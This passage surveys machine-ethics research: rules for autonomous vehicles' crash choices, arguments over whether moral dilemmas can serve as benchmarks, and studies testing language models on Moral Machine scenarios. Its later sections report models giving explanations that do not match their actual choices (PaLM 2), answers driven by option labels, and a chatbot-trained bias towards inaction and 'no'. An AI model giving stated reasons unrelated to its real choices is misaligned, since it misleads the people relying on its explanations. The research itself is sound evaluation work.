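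Paulo and Kirchmair start from *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*, a method that Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane developed for controversial technologies. Researchers should first screen out preferences that may reflect bias or a poorly designed survey, such as one that doesn't let people choose equal treatment. The better a policy fits the remaining public preferences and established moral theories, the more support it has. If the result is still unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker.

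They apply the method to age as follows:

- **Public preferences** are divided, because the Moral Machine's visitors favored the young but most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality.
- **Moral theories** are divided too. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian might favor the young because they have more years of life ahead.
- **Human rights** include a right to equality, and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore conclude that cars should ignore age.

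Hölzer welcomes the tie-breaker but finds the rest of the method underspecified, because Paulo and Kirchmair don't explain how to balance preferences against theories. Human rights may also add little new, since the right to equality and the Kantian objection rest on similar reasoning. Human rights may also rule out some policies without settling which of the rest is best.

Paulo and Kirchmair say the most important finding in their book may be that most people think it right to protect the larger group, but some of the evidence for this is also in dispute. They report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study chose to save more lives even when they could choose equality, while 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplement and thinks these figures are swapped. If so, the study conflicts with Bigman and Gray's first study and with the Moral Machine's sliders.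 Those two sources still support the book's conclusion, because both showed a preference for saving more lives even when people could choose equality.

Hölzer mainly objects that the book overestimates what cars can do. Like Davnall, Hölzer doubts that cars can identify people's characteristics or always count them. A car may also treat people unequally when no rule requires it. Children, for example, are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, so a car programmed to ignore age might still protect them less well. Surveys about whom to spare can't fix that, but the public could reasonably demand better sensors and separate test results for children.

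Paulo and Kirchmair recommend that cars reduce risk, put humans first, ignore personal characteristics, save the greatest number, obey traffic rules, and avoid active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. These aims conflict if a car can save five people only by swerving into one. Hölzer points out that Paulo and Kirchmair call risk reduction the overarching principle, and argues that until cars can reliably judge how dangerous swerving would be, this favors braking.

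### What regulators decided

Germany addressed the question before the Moral Machine's results appeared. Its transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen people, including philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. A former constitutional judge led the commission, which published twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

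Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property. Rule 8 says that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because too much depends on the particular situation. Rule 9 deals with crashes that a car cannot avoid, and has four parts:

- It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
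- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- It says that people involved in creating a risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile. They could plausibly mean that a company may adopt a policy that lowers everyone's risk, but nobody may trade one identified person's life for several others. However, in a crash, a car following such a policy might still hit one person to avoid hitting five. The fourth part is clearer. In Nyholm and Smids's example, it seems to forbid the car from swerving onto the pavement and killing a pedestrian to save its five passengers.

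Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving turned some of these ideas into requirements. As Hölzer summarizes, a car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

The European Union has a similar 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles. It bans weighting by personal characteristics and adds that a car must not rank the lives of people outside it below those of its passengers. But a car's strategy for avoiding crashes should take into account how vulnerable road users are. Presumably, the strategy may take into account that a cyclist has less protection than a driver. It is less clear whether it may also take into account that an 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 20-year-old, since frailty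 is both a vulnerability and a personal characteristic.

The table compares these rules with the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors.

| Moral Machine preference | German commission, 2017 | German law, 2021 | EU rule, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | Required | Required | Required |
| More lives over fewer | May be justifiable as a general policy | Only a general duty to reduce harm | Only a general duty to minimize risk |
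| The young, women, the fit and people of higher status | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Uninvolved people have protection | Not among the three requirements | People outside must not rank below passengers |

The sharpest conflict is over age, though the public is divided on it. The bans on considering gender, fitness and status are closer to public opinion than they appear in the table, since most people reject those distinctions when given the option.

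There has been little chance yet to see whether buyers accept the rules, because manufacturers in the EU could initially register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for cars that park themselves, and left the rules on choosing between people unchanged. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* treats the EU rule as within the scope of the Northern Ireland Protocol, a post-Brexit agreement that keeps some EU law in force in Northern Ireland.

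A United Nations regulation goes further towards removing the dilemma. Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane while a human stays ready to take over. Hölzer explains that such a system may swerve to avoid a crash only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for everyone, does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The second condition rules out swerving into one person to save five, so it conflicts with the preference for saving more lives, one of the few that most surveys support.

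In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), they set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. The United Nations (2026) then gave countries six months to object to the draft regulation on approving such vehicles, so it was not yet in force in early December.

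Noothigattu and colleagues intended their system to operate only in cases the law doesn't settle, so these laws would leave it with little to decide. In the EU, a car could not use the weights that voters gave to age, gender, fitness or profession, and the law already puts people before pets. Votes could still affect how much the car favors the larger group and whether it favors people who cross legally. But where a regulation like 157 applies, voters could not choose to save the larger group by having the car swerve into someone else.

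## Can a dilemma without an agreed answer serve as a benchmark?

Public preferences could guide a machine's choices and also supply the answer key for testing it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. ImageNet, for example, has more than 14 million photographs labeled with what they show, and a program's score is the share it labels correctly. Builders of moral machines have wanted a benchmark too, but it is much easier to agree on whether a photograph shows a chair than on whether to push a man off a footbridge.

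### A shared collection of dilemmas

In 2018 Bjørgen and colleagues proposed an open repository of dilemmas and built a prototype. Developers use different moral theories and different software, and companies keep their code secret. A regulator who wants to compare two systems may therefore have to give both the same cases and see what they do. Bjørgen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of case:

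- **Moral philosophy dilemmas** expose weaknesses in a theory. Counting lives may seem a good way to decide the trolley case, but it also tells the surgeon to kill a healthy person for their organs.
- **Common-sense dilemmas** are trivial for people but not for machines. In an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, a machine must choose between baking its user a cake and killing them. It has no reason to prefer the cake until someone programs or trains it to.
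- **Machine ethics dilemmas** arise only for machines. To stop terrorists from driving lorries into crowds, a driving system could take control whenever the driver was about to run people over. But hijackers could then stop any lorry by standing in front of it, and overpower the driver. The system would have to decide when to take control.

They thought the philosophers' dilemmas were less useful as benchmarks, because nobody expects a machine to compare moral theories. Its developers will either choose a theory for it or have it learn to tell right from wrong. They concluded, more mildly, that these dilemmas could still help showcase a system's advanced abilities.

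A tester can grade a system's response to Cake or death because the dilemma has a right answer, but Bjørgen and colleagues give no correct answer to the lorry case. They say that a system's response to the lorry case would indicate how good its moral reasoning is and reveal which values it follows. The second claim is easier to defend, because a tester could learn from the response how much weight the system gives to the driver's safety without knowing whether that weight is right.

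Their prototype had the same limitation. Each entry had nine fields, including the text of the dilemma, the possible actions and the duties involved, but none for a correct answer. They showed how to encode a dilemma in which a car must either hit a child who has tripped at the entrance to a tunnel or hit the wall and kill its passenger. Both actions override the passenger's autonomy. Driving on also harms a person, while swerving also harms the passenger and damages property. A program can compare the two lists of effects, but it needs a moral theory to work out which is worse.

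The collection did not become a standard. Marija Slavkovik supervised the project and Louise Dennis helped with it. In a 2026 paper with Xin Quan, Dennis and Slavkovik described the collection as a small set of examples whose usefulness nobody had tried to evaluate. They also reviewed later machine ethics benchmarks and knew of none that was used outside the team that developed it.

Nallur's 2020 survey described dilemmas as a "neutral" and "objective" way to test ethical machines (the quotation marks are in the original). They are neutral in that a tester can present the same dilemma to any machine, whatever theory or software it uses. But the scoring isn't neutral, because a tester who gives a point for pushing the man off the footbridge has sided with the utilitarians. Nallur conceded that the usual dilemmas may reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. Nallur also predicted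 that engineers would keep using them because they need some objective test and nobody had proposed an alternative, but that need doesn't make the results objective.

### LaCroix's argument

The philosopher Travis LaCroix made the main case against this practice in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric. It can measure how often a system is right only if the dataset contains the correct answers, which researchers call *ground truth*.
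2. Moral dilemmas have no right answer, by design.
3. To score a machine on a dilemma, researchers must therefore get an answer key from somewhere else, such as the Moral Machine's survey data.
4. A survey records what some people say they prefer.
5. The score therefore measures how closely the machine agrees with those people, not how ethical it is.

LaCroix calls it a category mistake to use such a dilemma as a benchmark (*A Category Mistake*, Blog of the APA, 2022). Researchers want to know which decision is ethically correct, LaCroix explains, but their data show only which one most respondents said they preferred. LaCroix also cites an estimate that nearly 6% of the labels in ImageNet are wrong, but people can find those errors by looking at the photographs again. Rechecking a survey can show that someone miscounted the answers, but it can't show that the majority was morally mistaken.

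Suppose 60% of the public would turn the trolley in a certain case and 40% would not. System A always turns it, and System B never does.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system agree with the majority? | 100% | 0% |
| What share of the public agrees with the system? | 60% | 40% |
| Does it agree with the majority after 11 people in every 100 stop favoring the turn? | 0% | 100% |

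System A leads by 100 points under one rule and by 20 under another. If 11 in every 100 people switched to opposing the turn, support would fall to 49% and the majority-based scores would swap, although neither system had changed. Scoring systems on how closely they match the 60/40 split wouldn't solve the problem, because a program that turned the trolley at random 60% of the time would get full marks without having a reason for any of its choices.

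The scores could still be useful. A company might want to know that 40% of the public would object to System A. But the company would make the category mistake LaCroix describes if it advertised System A as the more ethical one.

### Hard to answer, or impossible?

The most doubtful step is the claim that dilemmas have no right answer. LaCroix also makes the more cautious claim that a dilemma is difficult by design. But a difficult question can have a right answer, and mathematicians may work on a problem for centuries without doubting that it has a solution.

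Foot did not design all her cases to be difficult, either. She thought the verdicts on the driver and the judge were clear, and the hard part was explaining both. LaCroix aptly describes this method as a conditional: if your intuitions are roughly these, then a certain principle explains them. But the method works best when people are fairly sure of their verdicts.

LaCroix's argument still works with the weaker premise that testers don't know the right answer to a hard dilemma. Even if there is one, they can't mark a machine against it without knowing what it is. In Footbridge, about half of one large sample would push and most philosophers would not, so testers can't simply assume they know the answer.

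Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data would be the right tool for measuring social acceptability, but objects that researchers often present such results as measurements of ethics. This part of the dispute is largely about what to call the results. DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas that Dennis and colleagues review, avoids the problem because it is designed to reveal which values language models favor and has no definitive right answers.

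LaCroix accepts other uses of dilemmas, including the philosophers' method of varying a case to see which feature changes people's intuitions. Researchers can also use a dilemma as a proxy, as long as it represents their real target and they know what they are measuring. If philosophers had established that one moral theory was correct, dilemmas could test whether a machine followed it.

Testers can check whether a machine follows a theory without knowing whether the theory is correct, as with HERA and double effect. This is harder when nobody has stated the theory as precisely as HERA's designers did. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluations of moral reasoning in AI, points out that researchers lack a shared dataset of what different moral theories imply. Each benchmark uses its own, so if two benchmarks represent utilitarianism differently, it is hard to know what a difference in scores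 means.

### Is every ethics benchmark impossible?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) go further in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, arguing that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics, whether from dilemmas or anything else. A journal published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main argument concerns *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions. They say people who build ethics benchmarks assume that such facts exist and that we can know them. Many philosophers disagree. Emotivists think "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude, so it is neither true nor false. Error theorists think it is meant to state a moral fact, but that there are no such facts. If moral realism is false, LaCroix and Luccioni argue, ethics benchmarks have no ground truth.

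This shows only that benchmark builders rely on an assumption they haven't defended. It doesn't prove that ethics benchmarks are impossible, because LaCroix and Luccioni take no position on whether moral realism is false. In their draft, they called it "incoherent" to ask whether a machine's decision is in fact moral. In the 2025 version, they call the question "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)", which is more careful because a question that takes something for granted may still have an answer.

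LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a benchmark for ethics might be possible even if moral realism is false, just as researchers can test whether a program recognizes unicorns although unicorns don't exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns exist, and that people broadly agree on what counts as a unicorn. Without moral facts, they say, we could have accurate data only about things like preferences and conventions.

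But on this reply, agreement can be enough for accurate data about something that isn't real. People agree that a robot shouldn't kill its user instead of baking a cake at least as firmly as they agree that a unicorn has one horn. A benchmark made of such cases would measure whether a machine meets a standard that almost everyone shares. LaCroix and Luccioni would call that standard a social convention, but realists, emotivists and error theorists would presumably all want the machine to meet it.

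Their other argument doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. No dataset can include every situation a machine might meet. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position may lose a game, but a machine that meets an unfamiliar moral situation may hurt someone. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a machine is safe, but it doesn't show that an ethics benchmark is impossible. A driving test can't include every road either, and we still learn something about the driver from it.

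Their practical advice is more convincing than the impossibility claim. They imagine a company that trains a car on Moral Machine data, tests it on the same kind of data and then advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's. They would prefer researchers to talk about "values" rather than "ethics", because values always belong to somebody and researchers would have to say whose they were using. That would make the advertisement more honest, although it wouldn't settle which values a car should have.

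### Testing without an answer key

One reply to LaCroix is that almost everyone agrees on the answer to some variants. For example, nobody would object to turning the trolley onto an empty side track. People agree less about the standard switch case. LaCroix cites surveys in which a vast majority would pull the switch, but in the 42-country study about one person in five would not.

Laws and professional rules can supply answers to some harder cases. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces two benchmarks, on medical triage and medical law, made of real-world dilemmas that rules and regulations have partly resolved. A machine's score shows how well it follows those rules, which a hospital would want to know even if some of the rules could be better.

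Cases with clear answers can identify bad systems, but they are not useful for ranking the good ones. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that language models are starting to reach maximum scores on existing benchmarks of moral values and may have seen some of the questions during training.

Hard dilemmas can also expose faults without an answer key. Suppose a tester gives a chatbot the switch case 100 times with "turn the trolley" listed first and 100 times with it listed second. If the chatbot chooses to turn the trolley about 50 times in each set, it may be treating the options as equally good. If it chooses to turn the trolley 90 times in one set and 10 in the other, the order of the options is affecting its answer, and no sensible moral theory says the order matters. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests models for a similar weakness. The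 medical benchmarks also vary the context of each question and estimate a model's worst performance, which an average could hide.

Testers still have to make a moral judgement about which details are irrelevant. The order of the options clearly is, but the age of the victims is disputed, since many people want cars to spare the young and German law forbids it. Consistency isn't enough either, because a machine that always chose to kill the larger group would be consistent.

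Disagreement is an advantage for some purposes. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which tests introspection in language models, kept only dilemmas on which three AI judges disagreed strongly. If everyone gave the same answer, a model could presumably predict its own answer without knowing anything specific about itself.

### Preference and competence

A machine's preference is the option it tends to choose. Its *moral competence* is its ability to notice what matters morally in varied situations and to act on it for fitting reasons. A trolley case can reveal a preference, but it tests little of this ability, because the machine is told who is in danger, what the options are and what each will lead to. The choice also doesn't show the machine's reasons, since two machines might both turn the trolley, one because it compared the number of deaths and the other because it always picks the first option.

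Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan complain that benchmarks rarely specify which ability they test. They distinguish judging an option's moral qualities from assessing several options against one another and from choosing which one to act on. In their example, a user gives a chatbot a photo of an ex-partner and asks it to turn the photo into pornography. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it retrieves the information that creating revenge porn is wrong, and a moral choice if it refuses even though it could produce the picture. A chatbot might get the judgement right in a written test and still do what the user asked.

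Benchmarks for language models mostly test judgement. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) criticizes ETHICS, which it calls probably the most-cited dataset for testing language models' ethical capabilities, for focusing on general moral theory. Researchers have yet to establish how far moral theories influence behavior even in people.

It also matters who will act. Dennis and colleagues discuss a dilemma in which Hal and Carla both have diabetes. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla has some in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to go in. A machine that says whether Hal should break in is advising him, and he will decide for himself. The right advice for Hal might not be the right rule for a robot that could break in itself.

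Dennis and colleagues think that machine ethics has concentrated on hard dilemmas like this one partly because the field is close to moral philosophy. They think it has neglected questions that matter more to people who will live with these machines, such as whether a self-driving car will put safety before speed, whether a medical system will put patients before its designers' deals with drug companies, and whether a household robot will stop what it is doing to keep a child from falling down the stairs. Their paper reviews representative examples rather than the whole field, so it can't establish how widespread the neglect is, but the earlier programs that researchers tested on trolley cases fit the description. Cake or death tests basic competence only very crudely, because it spells out both options.

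Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could include questions without a single correct answer by accepting a range of answers and also evaluating the machine's reasons. People could then disagree with a machine's choice but still recognize that its reasons covered the right things. In Hal's case, for example, a tester might accept advice to break in or advice to call an ambulance first, but mark down any machine that told Hal to take the insulin without addressing whether Carla, who is also diabetic, would have enough left.

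## What do trolley tests show about language models?

Builders of earlier moral reasoning programs had to turn each dilemma into symbols, but a language model can read one in ordinary words. Researchers have therefore given chatbots many thousands of trolley cases and compared the answers with people's. The largest tests reuse the Moral Machine's car crash scenarios. These tests produce precise scores, but small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and a better score isn't always a moral improvement.

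### Turning the Moral Machine into a test

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, set out a method that several later studies reuse:

1. A program generates scenarios from the Moral Machine's characters and circumstances and describes each one in text. In one scenario, a car with failed brakes can continue ahead and kill three elderly people who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.
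2. The model has to say whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" is better for autonomous driving.
3. The researcher repeats this for up to 50,000 scenarios and discards answers that choose neither case.
4. The researcher calculates the model's nine AMCEs, as Awad and colleagues did for human visitors.
5. The score is the distance between the model's nine values and the human ones.

The distance is

*D* = √Σ(*m* − *h*)²

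Here *m* is the model's AMCE for one factor, *h* is the human AMCE for the same factor, and Σ adds up the nine squared differences. A distance of 0 means the model's AMCEs match the human ones on all nine factors.

Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.) The two GPT models came closest to the human values. PaLM 2 was furthest from them and slightly favored smaller groups over larger ones.

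The third step affects what the test can measure. Takemoto discarded about 5% of the GPT models' answers and 20% of Llama 2's, and left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never chose a case. The results therefore leave out models that decline to pick a victim, much as the Moral Machine gave visitors no way to ask for equal treatment.

### Do larger models come closer to people?

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3 and 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, Llama and Gemma. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 came closest to people, at 0.6. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models scored 0.7 to 0.8, Claude 3 Opus 1.2, and the two smaller Gemma 2 models about 2.0.

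Among open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer to people's judgments (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54). Newer versions were not reliably closer. For example, the distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1.

In January 2026 Takemoto published a larger study of size. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families. The fitted relation was

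*D* ∝ *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>

where *S* is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance by 10<sup>−0.10</sup>, or about 0.79, so the distance falls by 21%. Halving it would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounted for half of the variation between models.

Larger models might come closer for some other reason, such as better training methods. Takemoto therefore let each model family have its own starting point and its own relation with size, then added two more controls:

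- **Release date** made no detectable difference once the analysis included size (*p* = 0.76). But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study had little chance of detecting gradual improvement.
- **Extended reasoning**, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, brought models closer to people. The benefit was greater for small models. The fitted values imply a reduction of about 20% at 10 billion parameters and none at around 550 billion.

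With all the controls, the exponent was −0.12 instead of −0.10, so the relation with size does not seem to come from one family or from reasoning models alone. The study could not separate size from training data and computing power, which are usually greater for larger models. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates because their makers don't publish them.

### What does a short distance show?

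The scores are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. The human AMCEs in these studies are roughly 0.6 for species and for number, 0.5 for age, 0.4 for obeying the law, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness, 0.1 for gender and for pedestrians, and 0.06 for staying on course. We can use these values to work out how some imaginary models would score.

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
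| GPT-4, January 2024 | 0.6 |
| Imaginary: ignores age, gender, fitness and status, and otherwise matches people exactly | 0.6 |
| Imaginary: answers at random | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Imaginary: always spares people, larger groups, the young, women, the fit and those of higher status | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, two smaller versions | 2.0 |

A model that answers at random has a distance score of about 1.1, slightly better than Claude 3 Opus (lower is better). In the simplest version of Takemoto's 2026 analysis, the typical distance falls from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to 0.7 at a trillion, and passes the random score at roughly ten billion. Much of the improvement with size therefore takes models from worse than random to somewhat better than random.

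The imaginary model that always sides with the human majority on the six main factors scores worse than the coin because it is consistent. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared women only slightly more often than men, so a model that always spares women is far from the average, even though it favors the same side. A model scores well by dividing its answers as the public does, and a weighted coin could do that perfectly.

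This also weakens the common conclusion, suggested by Takemoto in 2023, that models may make more "uncompromising decisions" than people. The 52-model comparison includes several apparent examples. GPT-4's AMCEs for species and number were above 0.9, so it spared people and larger groups more than 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for human visitors. But the human figure is an average, and many visitors may have saved the larger group every time, so a single model with an AMCE of 0.9 could be no more uncompromising than they were.

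The second row of the table shows the biggest problem with using the score to choose software for a car. A model that followed the German ban on weighing personal characteristics would still score 0.6. To improve its score, it would have to start favoring the young, the fit, women and executives.

LaCroix's objection to grading machines against a survey applies here too. Takemoto acknowledges that the score compares models with the Moral Machine's mostly Western visitors rather than with a universal moral standard, but still describes it as measuring "moral judgment capabilities". The score measures how closely a model's average choices resemble those of one self-selected group.

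A program needs very little ability to reproduce such choices. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network of only 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine data. Its input is the number of characters of each type on each side, and it cannot read a sentence, yet it predicted 77% of visitors' choices in scenarios it had not seen. That figure may overstate its ability, because in a related test on the same data, always choosing the same side would have been right 78% of the time. The network also couldn't recognize a dilemma in a conversation or explain why it matters who dies.

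Departures from the human average can still be informative. Several models in the 52-model comparison, including Claude 3 Opus, favored less fit people and people of lower status, the reverse of the human pattern. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models across 50,400 trials and found biases involving protected attributes in all of them. Open-source models favored marginalized groups more strongly. A company would want to know about such biases, whichever groups they favor, before using a model to make decisions about people.

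### Changing the labels

These results mean little if a model's answers depend on how the options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's 2023 experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, and it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

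A model that always chooses the same label should have AMCEs of zero, so Oh and Demberg examined the scenarios and found that Takemoto's program had not balanced them. "Case 1" was paired with the larger group in 6,256 scenarios, three times as many as "Case 2" (2,086). There were similar imbalances in species, age, status, fitness and gender. A model that mostly picked "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor larger groups, pets, the old, men, the fit and people of high status, and one that mostly picked "Case 2" would seem to favor the opposite.

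PaLM 2's results look much like the second pattern. It favored people and women, and slightly favored smaller groups, the less fit and people of lower status. It may simply have leaned towards "Case 2", though Oh and Demberg did not test PaLM 2.

The imbalance could also have affected the scaling result. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto say they followed the earlier method for generating scenarios. Takemoto's 2026 paper also cites the 2023 study for its scenarios and mentions no correction. If small models rely more on labels, unbalanced scenarios would push them further from the human values, and part of the relation between size and distance from those values would reflect how well a model reads a multiple-choice question. Repeating the test with balanced scenarios would show how much of the relation remains.

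Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt, changing only details such as labels, punctuation and the order of the options. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, gave the same answer to all 16 in 12.6% of cases. Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3% of cases, and Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B in almost none. This is a demanding standard, since even a model with an independent 90% chance of giving its usual answer to each prompt would meet it in only about 19% of cases.

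Their results for single factors are more useful. They selected scenarios in which the groups differed in only one way and compared a model's answers to three prompts: the original, a reworded version, and the same reworded version with "(A)" and "(B)" as labels. If a model guessed every time, its three answers would fail to match in 75% of scenarios.

| Only difference between the groups | Scenarios in which Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer |
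|---|---|
| People or pets | 16% |
| More or fewer lives | 22% |
| Status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. That conclusion is too strong for the largest model, whose answers were fairly stable about species and numbers. Its answers were least stable about gender, which most people want a car to ignore, and a person with no preference about gender would also answer inconsistently. But the labels on the options should not affect the choices of a model without a preference, and swapping the two labels alone changed 37% of this model's answers across the full set of scenarios.

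All of these models are now old, and current ones may be much more stable. The finding still applies to the older results, because a habit of choosing "Case 2" can look like a moral preference when a model is tested with a single prompt.

### The same cases in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, avoided part of this problem by presenting every pair of options in both orders. They wrote 460 English dilemmas based on the Moral Machine and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They then tested 19 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen. To discourage refusals, they started the model's answer with an unfinished sentence that ended in "it should save".

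Their score is also a distance, but it covers six factors and uses the share of cases in which a model spares each group, so its values are smaller. Only Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored below 0.6. If the human shares match the worldwide AMCEs, random answers would score a little over 0.5, so the best models were about as close to people as random answers would be. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people, partly because it nearly always made the same choice on a given factor, such as sparing people over animals every time.

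Most models' choices varied between languages. Llama 3.1 70B always put people before animals in most languages, but valued animals more in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. For most models, Jin and colleagues found no relation between how widely a language is spoken and how closely the model's choices matched people's. They had expected closer matches in widely spoken languages, which have more text to learn from. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to people's choices in Luxembourgish, with a distance of 0.37, than in English, with a distance of 0.58.

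These differences do not show that a model has learned the values of Georgian speakers. A poor translation could change an answer too, and many countries share a language. Rewording a dilemma also changed some answers. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed in 76% of cases. Random answers would do so 37.5% of the time, so the models were responding partly to the content.

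GPT-3 refused to choose in 12% of cases, and newer models refused much more often. The newer models usually answered questions about species or the number of lives but avoided questions about gender, and a model can lose points on this test for declining to choose between a man and a woman. When Jin and colleagues altered some open models to refuse less, those models matched people better.

### Leaning towards inaction and "no"

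In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder studied how models advise on more realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow medically assisted suicide. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 questions that set self-interest against the common good.

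The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also tended to answer "no", however the researchers phrased the question. If one employee asks a chatbot "Should I report my boss?" and another asks "Should I keep quiet about my boss?", a model that answers "no" to both gives them opposite advice about the same situation. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the preprint of the study, lists GPT-4o as an exception in the second experiment.

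The third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points when the wording switched between "for doing X" and "if I don't do X", while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Training a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant may therefore have produced the biases, but a comparison within one model family can't show that the same happened to Claude or GPT.

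Trolley cases can give nearly the opposite impression. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, up to 100 times each. The models were generally much more utilitarian than people. Saving the greater number requires acting in most trolley cases, so these results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards inaction. Differences in models and wording may explain the conflict, as may the large amount of writing about trolleys in training data. In any case, a model's answers about trolleys are a poor guide to the advice it will give an employee about a dishonest boss.

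Engel and colleagues also told the models which moral principle to apply. Instructing GPT-4 to put duties before the number of lives saved had essentially no effect on its answers. o3-mini followed that instruction, but did not balance the two concerns when told to. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer but often refused to decide.

Newer models also seem to differ in how much they defer to users. The Decoder describes a benchmark of ethical dilemmas on which Claude was known as the conscientious model, Grok as the obedient one and GPT as the pragmatic one.

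### Does the stated reasoning produce the verdict?

A language model can explain its choice, unlike a program that only outputs "push". In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call for benchmarks that examine how and why models decide as well as what they decide. But a model's explanation helps with this only if it at least partly reflects how the model made the choice.

In Takemoto's first study, PaLM 2 gave reasons that did not match its choices. It sometimes saved the less fit group, and when Takemoto asked why, its explanation was often that fewer people would die, although the groups were the same size. It gave the same reason after choosing to save the smaller group, when more people would die. The unbalanced scenarios suggest that PaLM 2 may have been leaning towards a label. If so, the label influenced the choice, and the explanation about fewer deaths was a stock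 reason.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for such mismatches in 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and several versions of Qwen3. They collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem. Other language models then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6).

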